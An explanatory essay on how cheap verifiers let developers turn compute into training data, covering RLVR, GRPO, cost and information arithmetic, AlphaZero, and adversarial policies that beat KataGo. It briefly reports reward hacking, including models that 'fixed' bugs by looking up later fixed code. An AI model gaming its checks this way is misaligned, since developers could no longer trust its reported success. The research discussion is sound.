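# Cheap verification as the condition for turning compute into training data

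## What a verifier is and why the cost of checking matters

Large language models get most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of documents, then train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. The supply of good documents is finite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by experts, estimates that the public internet holds roughly $10^{13}$ tokens of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets approaching that size. Meanwhile, the computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year.

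A model can also write as much new text as the budget allows, but some of it is wrong, and a model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns the mistakes too. Over several rounds the quality can fall badly, an effect researchers call model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports this effect in two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news articles. In those experiments, selecting the training data with a verifier, a procedure for telling good outputs from bad, could prevent the collapse even if the verifier made mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of linear regression, a far simpler setting than a language model. In that setting, whether filtering helps depends on the amount of synthetic data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it filters.

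Many AI researchers conclude from this that a developer can turn computing power into new training data when good output can be sorted from bad easily and reliably, as with game results, numerical answers, unit tests and formal proofs. They think this is much harder when sorting is slow, expensive or open to dispute, as with essays, matters of judgment and empirical science.

### A worked example

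Suppose that each of seven islands independently holds treasure with probability 1/5. How likely is it that exactly four of them do? The answer is

$$\binom{7}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3=\frac{448}{15625}=0.028672.$$

A developer gives this question to a model 64 times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and gets 64 different pieces of working. The model in this role is the generator, and each complete piece of working is an attempt. Some attempts reach the correct answer, 448/15625. Others leave out the factor of 35, the number of ways to choose four islands out of seven, and end at 64/78125. A verifier takes the task and an attempt and returns a score. Here it can be a few lines of code that find the attempt's final answer and return 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

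The developer can then use the scores in two ways. One is to fine-tune the generator on the attempts that scored 1, adjusting the trained model's numerical parameters so that it becomes more likely to write similar text. The other is reinforcement learning, which uses the score as a reward and makes attempts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

Before 2024, the reward in language-model training usually came from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, replaced that network with a fixed function that gives a constant reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. It named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check. In a December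 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training.

A verifier does not always need a stored answer. A Sudoku puzzle can have several valid solutions, so the Sudoku verifier in *RLVE* (2025) tests whether the completed grid obeys the rules instead of comparing it with a precomputed solution. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems that can be checked from their statement alone from those that can be checked only by someone with privileged information, such as an answer key. If a program can both generate and check problems, there is no obvious limit to how many it can supply. In one *RLVE* environment, a model has to sort a list of numbers, and the program makes the task harder by making the list longer. A programmer could do much the same with the islands, varying their number and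 computing each new answer from the formula.

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake: they reject correct attempts (false negatives) and accept wrong ones (false positives). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each. A rule-based checker that expected a fraction rejected a model's correct answer of 0.028672. In the other example, a model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. It wrote out a different series and left its answer boxes empty, but a language model acting as verifier accepted the result. Over 500 mathematics problems, the rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives. The language model was meant to read answers more flexibly, but it made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives.

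### Wei, Karpathy and Patel

The best-known statement of the claim dates from July 2025. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and added that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He broke "verifiable" down into five properties:

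1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

The island problem has the first three properties, and the fourth if the code can read decimals. It lacks the fifth, since answers of 0.03 and 12 both score zero. Wei replies that averaging right-or-wrong scores over many such problems still gives a graded measure. His example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. It comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them. Any valid packing can be scored by the size of the outer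 hexagon, and smaller is better. Wei explains the law by saying that a network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of signal.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) argues that neural networks let developers automate whatever they can verify, because training searches for the program, whereas programmers in the 1980s could automate whatever they could specify as explicit rules. He set three conditions for the environment in which a model practises. It must be resettable, so that each new attempt can start from the same place; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Only the last condition is about the verifier. Wei's list is almost entirely about the check, so a task can meet every item on it and still give a model no workable way to practise.

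In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. By this he means that a developer can run a great many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. His main evidence is the slow progress of models at operating ordinary websites and applications, but his other examples show the logic more clearly. A court case ends in a verdict, an election in a count and a trading day in a profit or a loss, all of which are easy to read. Yet the attempt takes place in the world and may last months or years, and no one can rerun the same trial a thousand times with small changes to find out which move won it. Patel thinks this matters so much because current models need enormous numbers of examples to learn anything. A learner that got more out of each attempt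 could learn from fewer.

### What "cheap" covers

Wei compares the effort of checking a solution with the effort of finding one. Checking is far easier for Sudoku, crosswords, and research questions whose answers take hundreds of web pages to find but only one search to confirm. He also includes the code behind Instagram, since any user can see whether the site works (though not whether it has a security hole). The two efforts are about equal for adding two 900-digit numbers or checking somebody else's data-processing program. Some solutions take much longer to check than to propose. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to invent, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

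A task can move from one group to another. Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easier. Once the correct sum has been recorded, the 900-digit addition is as easy to check as anything on his list, and a good set of test cases makes many programming problems just as easy to check. "Cheap" therefore conflates the effort of preparing a check, the effort of running it once, and the consequences of its errors, which can differ enormously for the same task.

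Much of the money goes into preparation. Chris Barber and JS Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked 18 people in the business of building training tasks what the tasks cost. Several agreed on a range of 200 to 2,000 dollars for one task with its grader, with rare and complex software tasks reaching 20,000. A replica of a website for models to practise on costs about 20,000 dollars on one estimate, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about 300,000. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that even rule sets for comparing mathematical answers take time and expertise to write and still miss cases, such as equivalent expressions or a duration given in different units. Someone also has to decide what counts as correct before a machine can confirm it, so Keles, a programmer who has written several essays on verifiability, doubts that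 two people would ever write the same tests for the same system. Most tasks that come out of real use have no verifier at all, and *Veritas* (2026), a system for producing verifiers automatically, is meant to solve this problem.

A developer pays for preparation once but pays for the check on every one of many attempts, so an expensive answer key can be worth buying even when a moderately priced expert would cost too much. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example with 64 attempts per task in each training run and five runs over the task's life, for a total of 320 attempts and about 2,400 dollars of computing. Mechanize sells such tasks and is arguing that buyers should spend more on them, so its figures deserve some caution. On those figures, a 2,000-dollar task adds only about six dollars to each attempt. A person who charged ten dollars to read each attempt would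 add 3,200 dollars, more than the computing itself, while code that compares two fractions would add almost nothing.

A verifier's errors also harm training. False negatives, where it rejects correct answers, waste good attempts and can be common. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports a test of four answer checkers on correct answers rewritten in provably equivalent forms. The strictest checker accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, a false positive, training reinforces whatever got that answer accepted. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the most important mark of a good training task is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model learns to pass the verifier's check without doing the intended task. One of them described models that "fixed" a bug by looking up later versions of the code, in which a human programmer had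 already repaired it.

Reducing one of these costs tends to raise another. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the automatically written verifiers in *Veritas* mostly erred by rejecting correct work, while the official verifiers more often accepted wrong work. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, the choice of who or what supplies the judgment determines how much a verifier costs, how often a developer can consult it and how much its score can prove.

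### How much the claim asserts

Wei's word "proportional" is best read as a conjecture that more verifiable tasks are easier to train on, other things being equal. Nobody has a unit of verifiability, and Wei gives no rule for combining his five properties into a single quantity. His evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the benchmark record includes few tasks that are hard to check and provides little evidence about how fast AI has progressed on them. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) comes closer to a measurement, with an index of how feasible reinforcement learning would be for different job tasks. However, the index rates the features of tasks and doesn't measure how much a model would improve if trained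 on each of them.

Keles offers a counterexample to the bolder half of the law, which says that AI will solve anything that is solvable and easy to verify. Splitting a large number into its prime factors is very hard, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. The check doesn't show how wrong a failed answer is, and mathematicians know of no pattern that would let a learner improve on the known algorithms by practice. Keles concludes that the check must show progress as well as success. Wei could answer that factorisation lacks his fifth property, graded feedback, or that very large cases are not "possible to solve". The first answer makes graded feedback more important than his remark about averaging implies, because a model that fails every attempt has an average score of zero. The second risks making the law true by definition.

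Factorisation tests whether a cheap check is enough for progress. The claim that one is necessary has a strong form and a weaker one. The strong form is that there is no progress without a cheap check. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued something like this in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), long before language models. He wrote that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge without human help, because a system that depends on people to catch its errors can never outgrow what they can monitor. He noted that even Deep Blue, the chess machine that tested its moves by searching through their consequences, judged positions with a hand-tuned formula that it never tested. Taken literally, the strong form is contradicted by language models, which learned to translate and summarise by imitating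 human text without a verifier. The weaker form, that a cheap check is needed to go beyond what human text already supplies, is more plausible. Patel's version is close to this, since he expects models to struggle wherever nobody can build a replayable training target.

The weak form of the claim is that progress is faster when checking takes few resources. This is roughly Karpathy's position. He accepts that a model can improve at tasks nobody can verify, through imitation or skills that carry over from other training, but he expects those tasks to lag.

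In practice, the two forms differ on how far skills transfer. According to Patel, the leading laboratories are betting that training on millions of verifiable tasks will produce general abilities, such as working for weeks on an open-ended problem, that transfer to tasks with no verifier. If that happens, the strong form is wrong, but the weak form may still be right. Patel regards the question as open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement among experts, with most of the evidence still coming from mathematics and programming. The weak form would be in doubt only if the same amount of computing produced as much improvement on hard-to-check tasks as on easy-to-check ones.

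## How sampling and checking turn compute into training data

RLVR and related methods repeat the steps of the island example in a loop. After each round of sampling, checking and training, the adjusted generator attempts the next tasks. A large training run has thousands of these rounds.

The attempts have to differ from one another. If the generator always wrote the most likely next token, all 64 attempts at the island problem would be identical, and there would be no better ones for the verifier to pick out. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this variation among the conditions for a model to improve from its own output. It also lists a verifier whose scores carry some information about quality and a training step that moves the model towards the better attempts.

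### Training on the passes

The simplest version of the training step, fine-tuning on only the attempts that passed, goes by the name of rejection sampling. Song and colleagues write it as

$$f_{t+1}=\arg\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim f_t}\Big[\log f(y\mid x)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat u(x,y)\ge\tau\big]\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a task, $y$ is an attempt by the current generator $f_t$, and $\hat u$ is the verifier's score. The last factor is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts drop out of the sum. The next generator, $f_{t+1}$, is the one that gives the highest probability to the attempts that passed.

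STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, applied this to written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the developer fine-tunes it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and the cycle repeats. When the model gets a question wrong, the developer gives it the right answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads there. Researchers often call repeated rounds of this expert iteration. The term comes from game-playing programs, in which a slow search finds better moves than the network would pick alone and the network then learns to imitate the search.

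Training results depend on which version of the generator writes the attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two forms of rejection sampling on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One took all its attempts from the initial model, while the other took fresh attempts from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, but later the fresh attempts gave clearly better results on both benchmarks tested. By then the old attempts no longer resembled what the model would write.

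### Learning from the failures too

Rejection sampling makes no use of failed attempts. If half the attempts at the island problem leave out the factor of 35, nothing in the fine-tuning data discourages that mistake directly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, trains on passes and failures together. The generator makes a group of $G$ attempts at one task, the attempts get scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each attempt then receives an "advantage":

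$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the advantage of larger magnitude. If 7 of the 8 were correct, each correct attempt would get +0.38 and the wrong one would get −2.65.

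Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the core of the update that follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\eta}{G}\big(\hat A_1 g_1+\hat A_2 g_2+\dots+\hat A_G g_G\big),\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ to make attempt $y_i$ more likely, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The full algorithm also keeps a single update from changing the probability of any token too much, and penalises the generator for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

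GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt sets up the binomial formula correctly and then makes an error in the last multiplication, GRPO discourages the good setup as much as the error. Over many attempts this should average out, since good setups turn up more often in attempts that pass, but it's one reason the method needs so many attempts. GRPO's predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), used a second network of about the same size as the generator to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline instead, which saves the memory and computing that the second network required.

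The details of the formula are not fully settled. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on how a developer computes the standard deviation. The figures above divide by 8 inside the square root; dividing by 7, as statisticians do for a sample, would give +1.62 and −0.54. Some researchers would drop the standard deviation altogether, because dividing by it inflates the weight of tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training with rewards, notes that hard tasks with only a few correct attempts then count for less, though the model may learn most from these tasks. If a group's weight is the sum of the sizes of its advantages, a group with 1 success in 8 has about 66% of the weight of a group with 4 in 8 when the developer divides by the standard deviation, and 44% otherwise.

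In *DeepSeekMath*, the generator made 64 attempts at each of about 144,000 questions, and a learned reward model scored them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed check instead. It applied GRPO to a model straight after pre-training, without human examples of reasoning, and rewarded correct final answers and the right output format. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working also grew longer and came to include checking and backtracking, which nobody had demonstrated to it.

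This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote working that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, the company alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning. Next it used rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set that also covered tasks such as writing, and it finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Making the working more readable lowered the model's AIME score at first. An early version followed instructions far better but scored only 59.0%, and later stages brought the score back up to 79.8%.

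### The price of a correct example

If the verifier makes no mistakes and each attempt is correct with probability $p$, the developer needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get one correct one. The developer pays to write and check all of them, including the wrong ones, so

$$\text{cost per correct example}=\frac{\text{cost of an attempt}+\text{cost of a check}}{p}.$$

Suppose a model solves a hard task on 1% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $0.02. If checking an attempt costs $0.001, a correct example costs $0.021/0.01, or $2.10. If an expert has to check each attempt for $100, a correct example costs $100.02/0.01, or about $10,000, because the expert reads a hundred attempts on average to find one that is right. For that money the developer could probably pay the expert to write several good answers from scratch, and there would be no reason to sample from the model.

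Making a check cheaper helps only up to a point. A free check would lower the $2.10 to $2.00, because the attempts account for nearly all of the cost. Any further savings would have to come from cheaper attempts or a higher pass rate. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 10% would cut the cost tenfold with either check.

### Tasks that teach nothing

The formula makes easy tasks look like the best bargain, since correct examples cost least where the model almost always succeeds. But a model learns little from being right about what it already gets right. GRPO makes this exact. If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. The chance that a group of $G$ attempts is mixed, and so gives a signal, is

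$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}.$$

For $p=1\%$ and $G=8$, this chance is about 8%. The developer runs all eight attempts in every group but gets nothing from roughly twelve groups in thirteen. Larger groups help, but less than proportionally. Running 64 attempts takes eight times as much compute and raises the chance to 47%, about six times as high.

| Pass rate | Cost per correct example, $0.001 check | Cost per correct example, $100 check | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed |
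|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $21.00 | $100,020 | 0.8% |
| 1% | $2.10 | $10,002 | 7.7% |
| 10% | $0.21 | $1,000 | 57% |
| 50% | $0.04 | $200 | 99% |
| 90% | $0.02 | $111 | 57% |
| 99% | $0.02 | $101 | 7.7% |

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that several measures of the signal in a group, including this one, peak at a pass rate of 50%. Rad and colleagues find that learning speed also peaks there in a simplified model of GRPO with a perfect verifier. In their model, the pass rate $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, so learning is about 127 times faster at 50% than at 1%. Real models learn from many tasks at once and carry skills between them, so the exact factor may not hold for them.

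The waste is large in practice. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, only about 26 of the 64 groups in each batch contained both successes and failures. They developed a method that adjusts the difficulty of the task when a group is lopsided. If only one or two of eight attempts succeed, the training program makes the task easier by replaying the opening steps of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it makes the task harder by replaying the opening of a failed attempt. With this method, the model matched the ordinary run's best score in about half the time. But the program still discards any group in which all eight attempts fail, because it has no successful attempt to replay.

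If the pass rate $p$ is zero, no amount of checking helps. The cost formula divides by zero, and in the model of Rad and colleagues the pass rate stays at zero however long training goes on. A very small pass rate is almost as bad. At one in a million, each correct example costs $21,000 even with the $0.001 check. A developer has to raise the pass rate first, for instance with easier tasks, hints or human demonstrations. Partly because of this arithmetic, researchers disagree about whether RLVR ever gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could sometimes do before.

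### One bit per attempt

Even at the ideal pass rate, a pass or a fail conveys very little. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a predictable answer carries less than that. For a pass rate $p$ the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than pre-training does for the same amount of computing. In pre-training, the model predicts each token and then learns what it was, which provides at most about 16 bits, and perhaps 3 bits once training is well under way. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole attempt before it gets a single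 bit of feedback. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by the reasoning models of the time, and a million for an agent on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. On the longer tasks, the model would get around a millionth as much information for the same computing. Patel makes a similar comparison. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes his view that pre-training has to raise the pass rate to a useful level before reinforcement learning can do much.

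This limit remains even if checking takes no compute and is never wrong, because a pass/fail check still returns only one bit at the end of a million tokens. Ord acknowledges that a graded score could return more, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

The argument is hard to reconcile with how well reinforcement learning works. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. At no more than one bit per attempt, those 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Yet the model's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points.

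The same experiments suggest that the amount of information is small. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of feedback. Peak performance was the same whether training could change all 8 billion of the model's parameters or only a small add-on with 3 million. The company had predicted this from the one-bit argument, since even the add-on could store far more information than the feedback contained. The result shows that a large gain on a benchmark can come from a very small change to the model, though it doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

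*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that reinforcement learning can work with so few bits because all of them concern whether the model solved the problem. Most of what a model learns in pre-training, by contrast, concerns the wording of particular documents and has little bearing on whether it can solve a given problem. The author calls this account speculative. It rests partly on the observation that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning gives feedback on every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt passed. Picking out the one success in a hundred attempts conveys $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, however long the text is.

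The two essays agree on more than their titles suggest. Ord says that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that some bits are much more useful than others. The reply accepts that reinforcement learning provides few bits and works only on a model that is already strong, which is why developers now add "mid-training", or ordinary next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks to come. Ord's best guess is that the shortage of bits will make models improve greatly at what they practise and little elsewhere. The reply also expects uneven abilities, for much the same reason. We can therefore infer little from the information argument about how far a model can get on a task whose results are easy to check. The argument gives more reason to doubt that the gains will spread to tasks that are harder to check.

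### Why unfiltered output degrades a model

Without the verifier, nothing in the loop would favor correct attempts over incorrect ones. If 20% of the model's attempts are correct and it trains on all of them equally, it learns to be right 20% of the time, which it already was. In practice it gets worse, because each round works from a finite sample and copies it imperfectly. If one attempt in a thousand uses some useful method, a set of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model trained only on that set is likely to use the method less, which makes the next round even less likely to include it. Copying errors also accumulate, since nothing in the loop corrects them.

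Selection changes what the model imitates. With a perfect verifier, all of the training examples are correct even if only 20% of the attempts were. An imperfect verifier that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones still raises the share of correct examples from 20% to 40%. This is the basic reason that selection with an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse in *Beyond Model Collapse*. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds in its analysis of linear regression that, over many rounds, the verifier's bias determines where the model ends up.

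The verifier also needs information that the generator lacks. Song and colleagues had models generate 128 answers to each mathematics question and judge those answers themselves, then measured how much filtering by these judgments improved accuracy. The smallest models gained nothing under nearly every judging method. Larger models gained at first, but as they were repeatedly trained on their filtered answers, the benefit of filtering fell to zero within a handful of rounds, regardless of model size. Checking against a stored answer or a set of unit tests doesn't lose its benefit in this way, because the result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

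Filtering protects accuracy better than it protects variety. The models in *Mind the Gap* also gave less varied answers as the rounds went on. Rad and colleagues find a similar effect in theory, even with a perfect verifier. If a task has several correct methods, the one the model used most often at the start gradually crowds out the others, because the verifier gives them all the same score. A developer who cares about rare methods has to find another way to preserve them.

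### Where the tasks come from

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability depends on three things: hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. The verifier remains useful as the model improves, but the model's pass rate on each question climbs towards 100% and the question stops providing a training signal. The developer therefore constantly needs harder questions.

The first source was questions people had already written, mostly for students. *DeepSeekMath* used 144,000 questions related to two standard collections of school and competition problems. Many problems in such collections are too easy to be useful for training a good model. Zhu and colleagues had a small model attempt each problem in a mathematics collection eight times and removed every problem it solved at least 75% of the time. About 15,000 problems remained, and a stronger model would have left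 fewer.

For tasks that require using a computer, the developer needs an environment as well as a question. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, gives the example of teaching a model to use banking websites, for which trainers build a practice site that allows for almost every step a customer could take. Kantrowitz also reports that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to several large developers, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures come from a Scale manager and describe one supplier's business, but they fit the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave.

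Agents need copies of websites to practice on because, as Dwarkesh Patel points out, Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents trying out the same purchase. He expects these copies to cost less once models can program well enough to build them, and notes that rebuilding a complex application would be good practice for a model learning to program. He also estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and considers it a waste that the model learns nothing from this work. But few of those requests have a verifier or allow a second try.

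The remaining source of problems is the model itself. In Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, one model both sets problems and solves them, starting with no human-written problems. The problems concern short computer programs. The model might have to work out what a program returns for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to validate each problem and check the answers.

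The model also gets a reward for the problems it sets. The reward is zero if it always or never solves the problem, and 1 minus the pass rate otherwise. This discourages the model from setting problems it can't learn from. However, the reward is highest for problems the model rarely solves, while a group of attempts is most informative when half of them succeed. A problem solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved four times gets 0.5.

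Such problems get harder as the model improves. The method works because the interpreter can run any program the model writes and return the right output using very little compute. A model could generate a million essay questions just as easily, but it would have to grade the answers itself.

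## Game results and numerical answers

The rules of chess determine who has won as well as which moves are legal, so a program that can play the game can also score it, without the stored answer needed to check an attempt at the island problem. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on this to build AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) first described AlphaZero, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) gave a fuller account.

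### AlphaZero's training cycle

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf p$, and an estimate, $v$, of how the game will end. Before each move, the program searches 800 lines of play from the current position, preferring moves that it has tried less often, that the network rates as probable, or that have led to good positions. The number of times the search visited each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$, which are usually better than the network's own because they take some of the consequences into account. AlphaZero picks a move using $\boldsymbol\pi$, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends.

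The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate approaches the actual result, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats as in the expert iteration described earlier, with actual game results added as a check.

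A game gives the network much more to learn from than the single bit a language model gets from a pass or fail. Each position comes with search probabilities to imitate and the game's final result. The referee supplies only the result, but the search probabilities depend on the network's estimates, which training keeps correcting against actual results.

AlphaZero used most of its hardware to play games. In the 2018 version, 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips for running neural networks) generated games, while 16 second-generation chips trained the network. In the 2017 chess run, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. Nine hours on 5,000 chips equals about five years of work for a single chip.

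| Game | Self-play games, 2017 run | Training time, 2017 | Training time, 2018 | Result of the 2018 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on evaluation rules written and tuned largely by hand. AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program. AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training.

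### A free referee and a well-matched opponent

A referee that applies the rules of chess makes no false positives or false negatives, because the rules define what counts as a win. Someone still has to choose the rules. For example, Silver and colleagues counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws, and scored Go by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply mechanically.

Self-play also provides tasks at the right level of difficulty. AlphaZero's first network played at random and would have lost every game to Stockfish, so it would have learned almost nothing from the results. When the network plays a copy of itself, the two are equally strong and the results stay mixed, close to the 50% pass rate at which a group of attempts gives the most training signal. The opponent improves along with the network, so nobody has to look for harder tasks.

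In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a new network against a fixed, far stronger opponent. With random parameters, the new network would have lost almost every game, so they started it against early versions of the opponent and moved it to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold.

DeepMind's summary of the work, *AlphaZero*, suggests that the same algorithm could master potentially any game of perfect information, where both players can see the whole position. Such games provide both a perfect simulator and a perfect referee, which few other tasks do.

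### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The fixed opponent in those experiments was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues trained "adversaries" solely to beat it. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its parameters.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones inside territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as players do when there is nothing left to gain, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that the stones were dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, on which KataGo had trained, the stones stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count, so the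 adversary won.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of connected stones. The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary, which otherwise played Go poorly. Human experts also learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

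Although the referee had scored KataGo's training games exactly, a program learns from correct results only about the positions that come up. Ideal self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training fell well short of that ideal.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to training. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games began from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against it. One of them beat a KataGo network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another used a trick that didn't involve a ring, and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo used fewer search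 steps.

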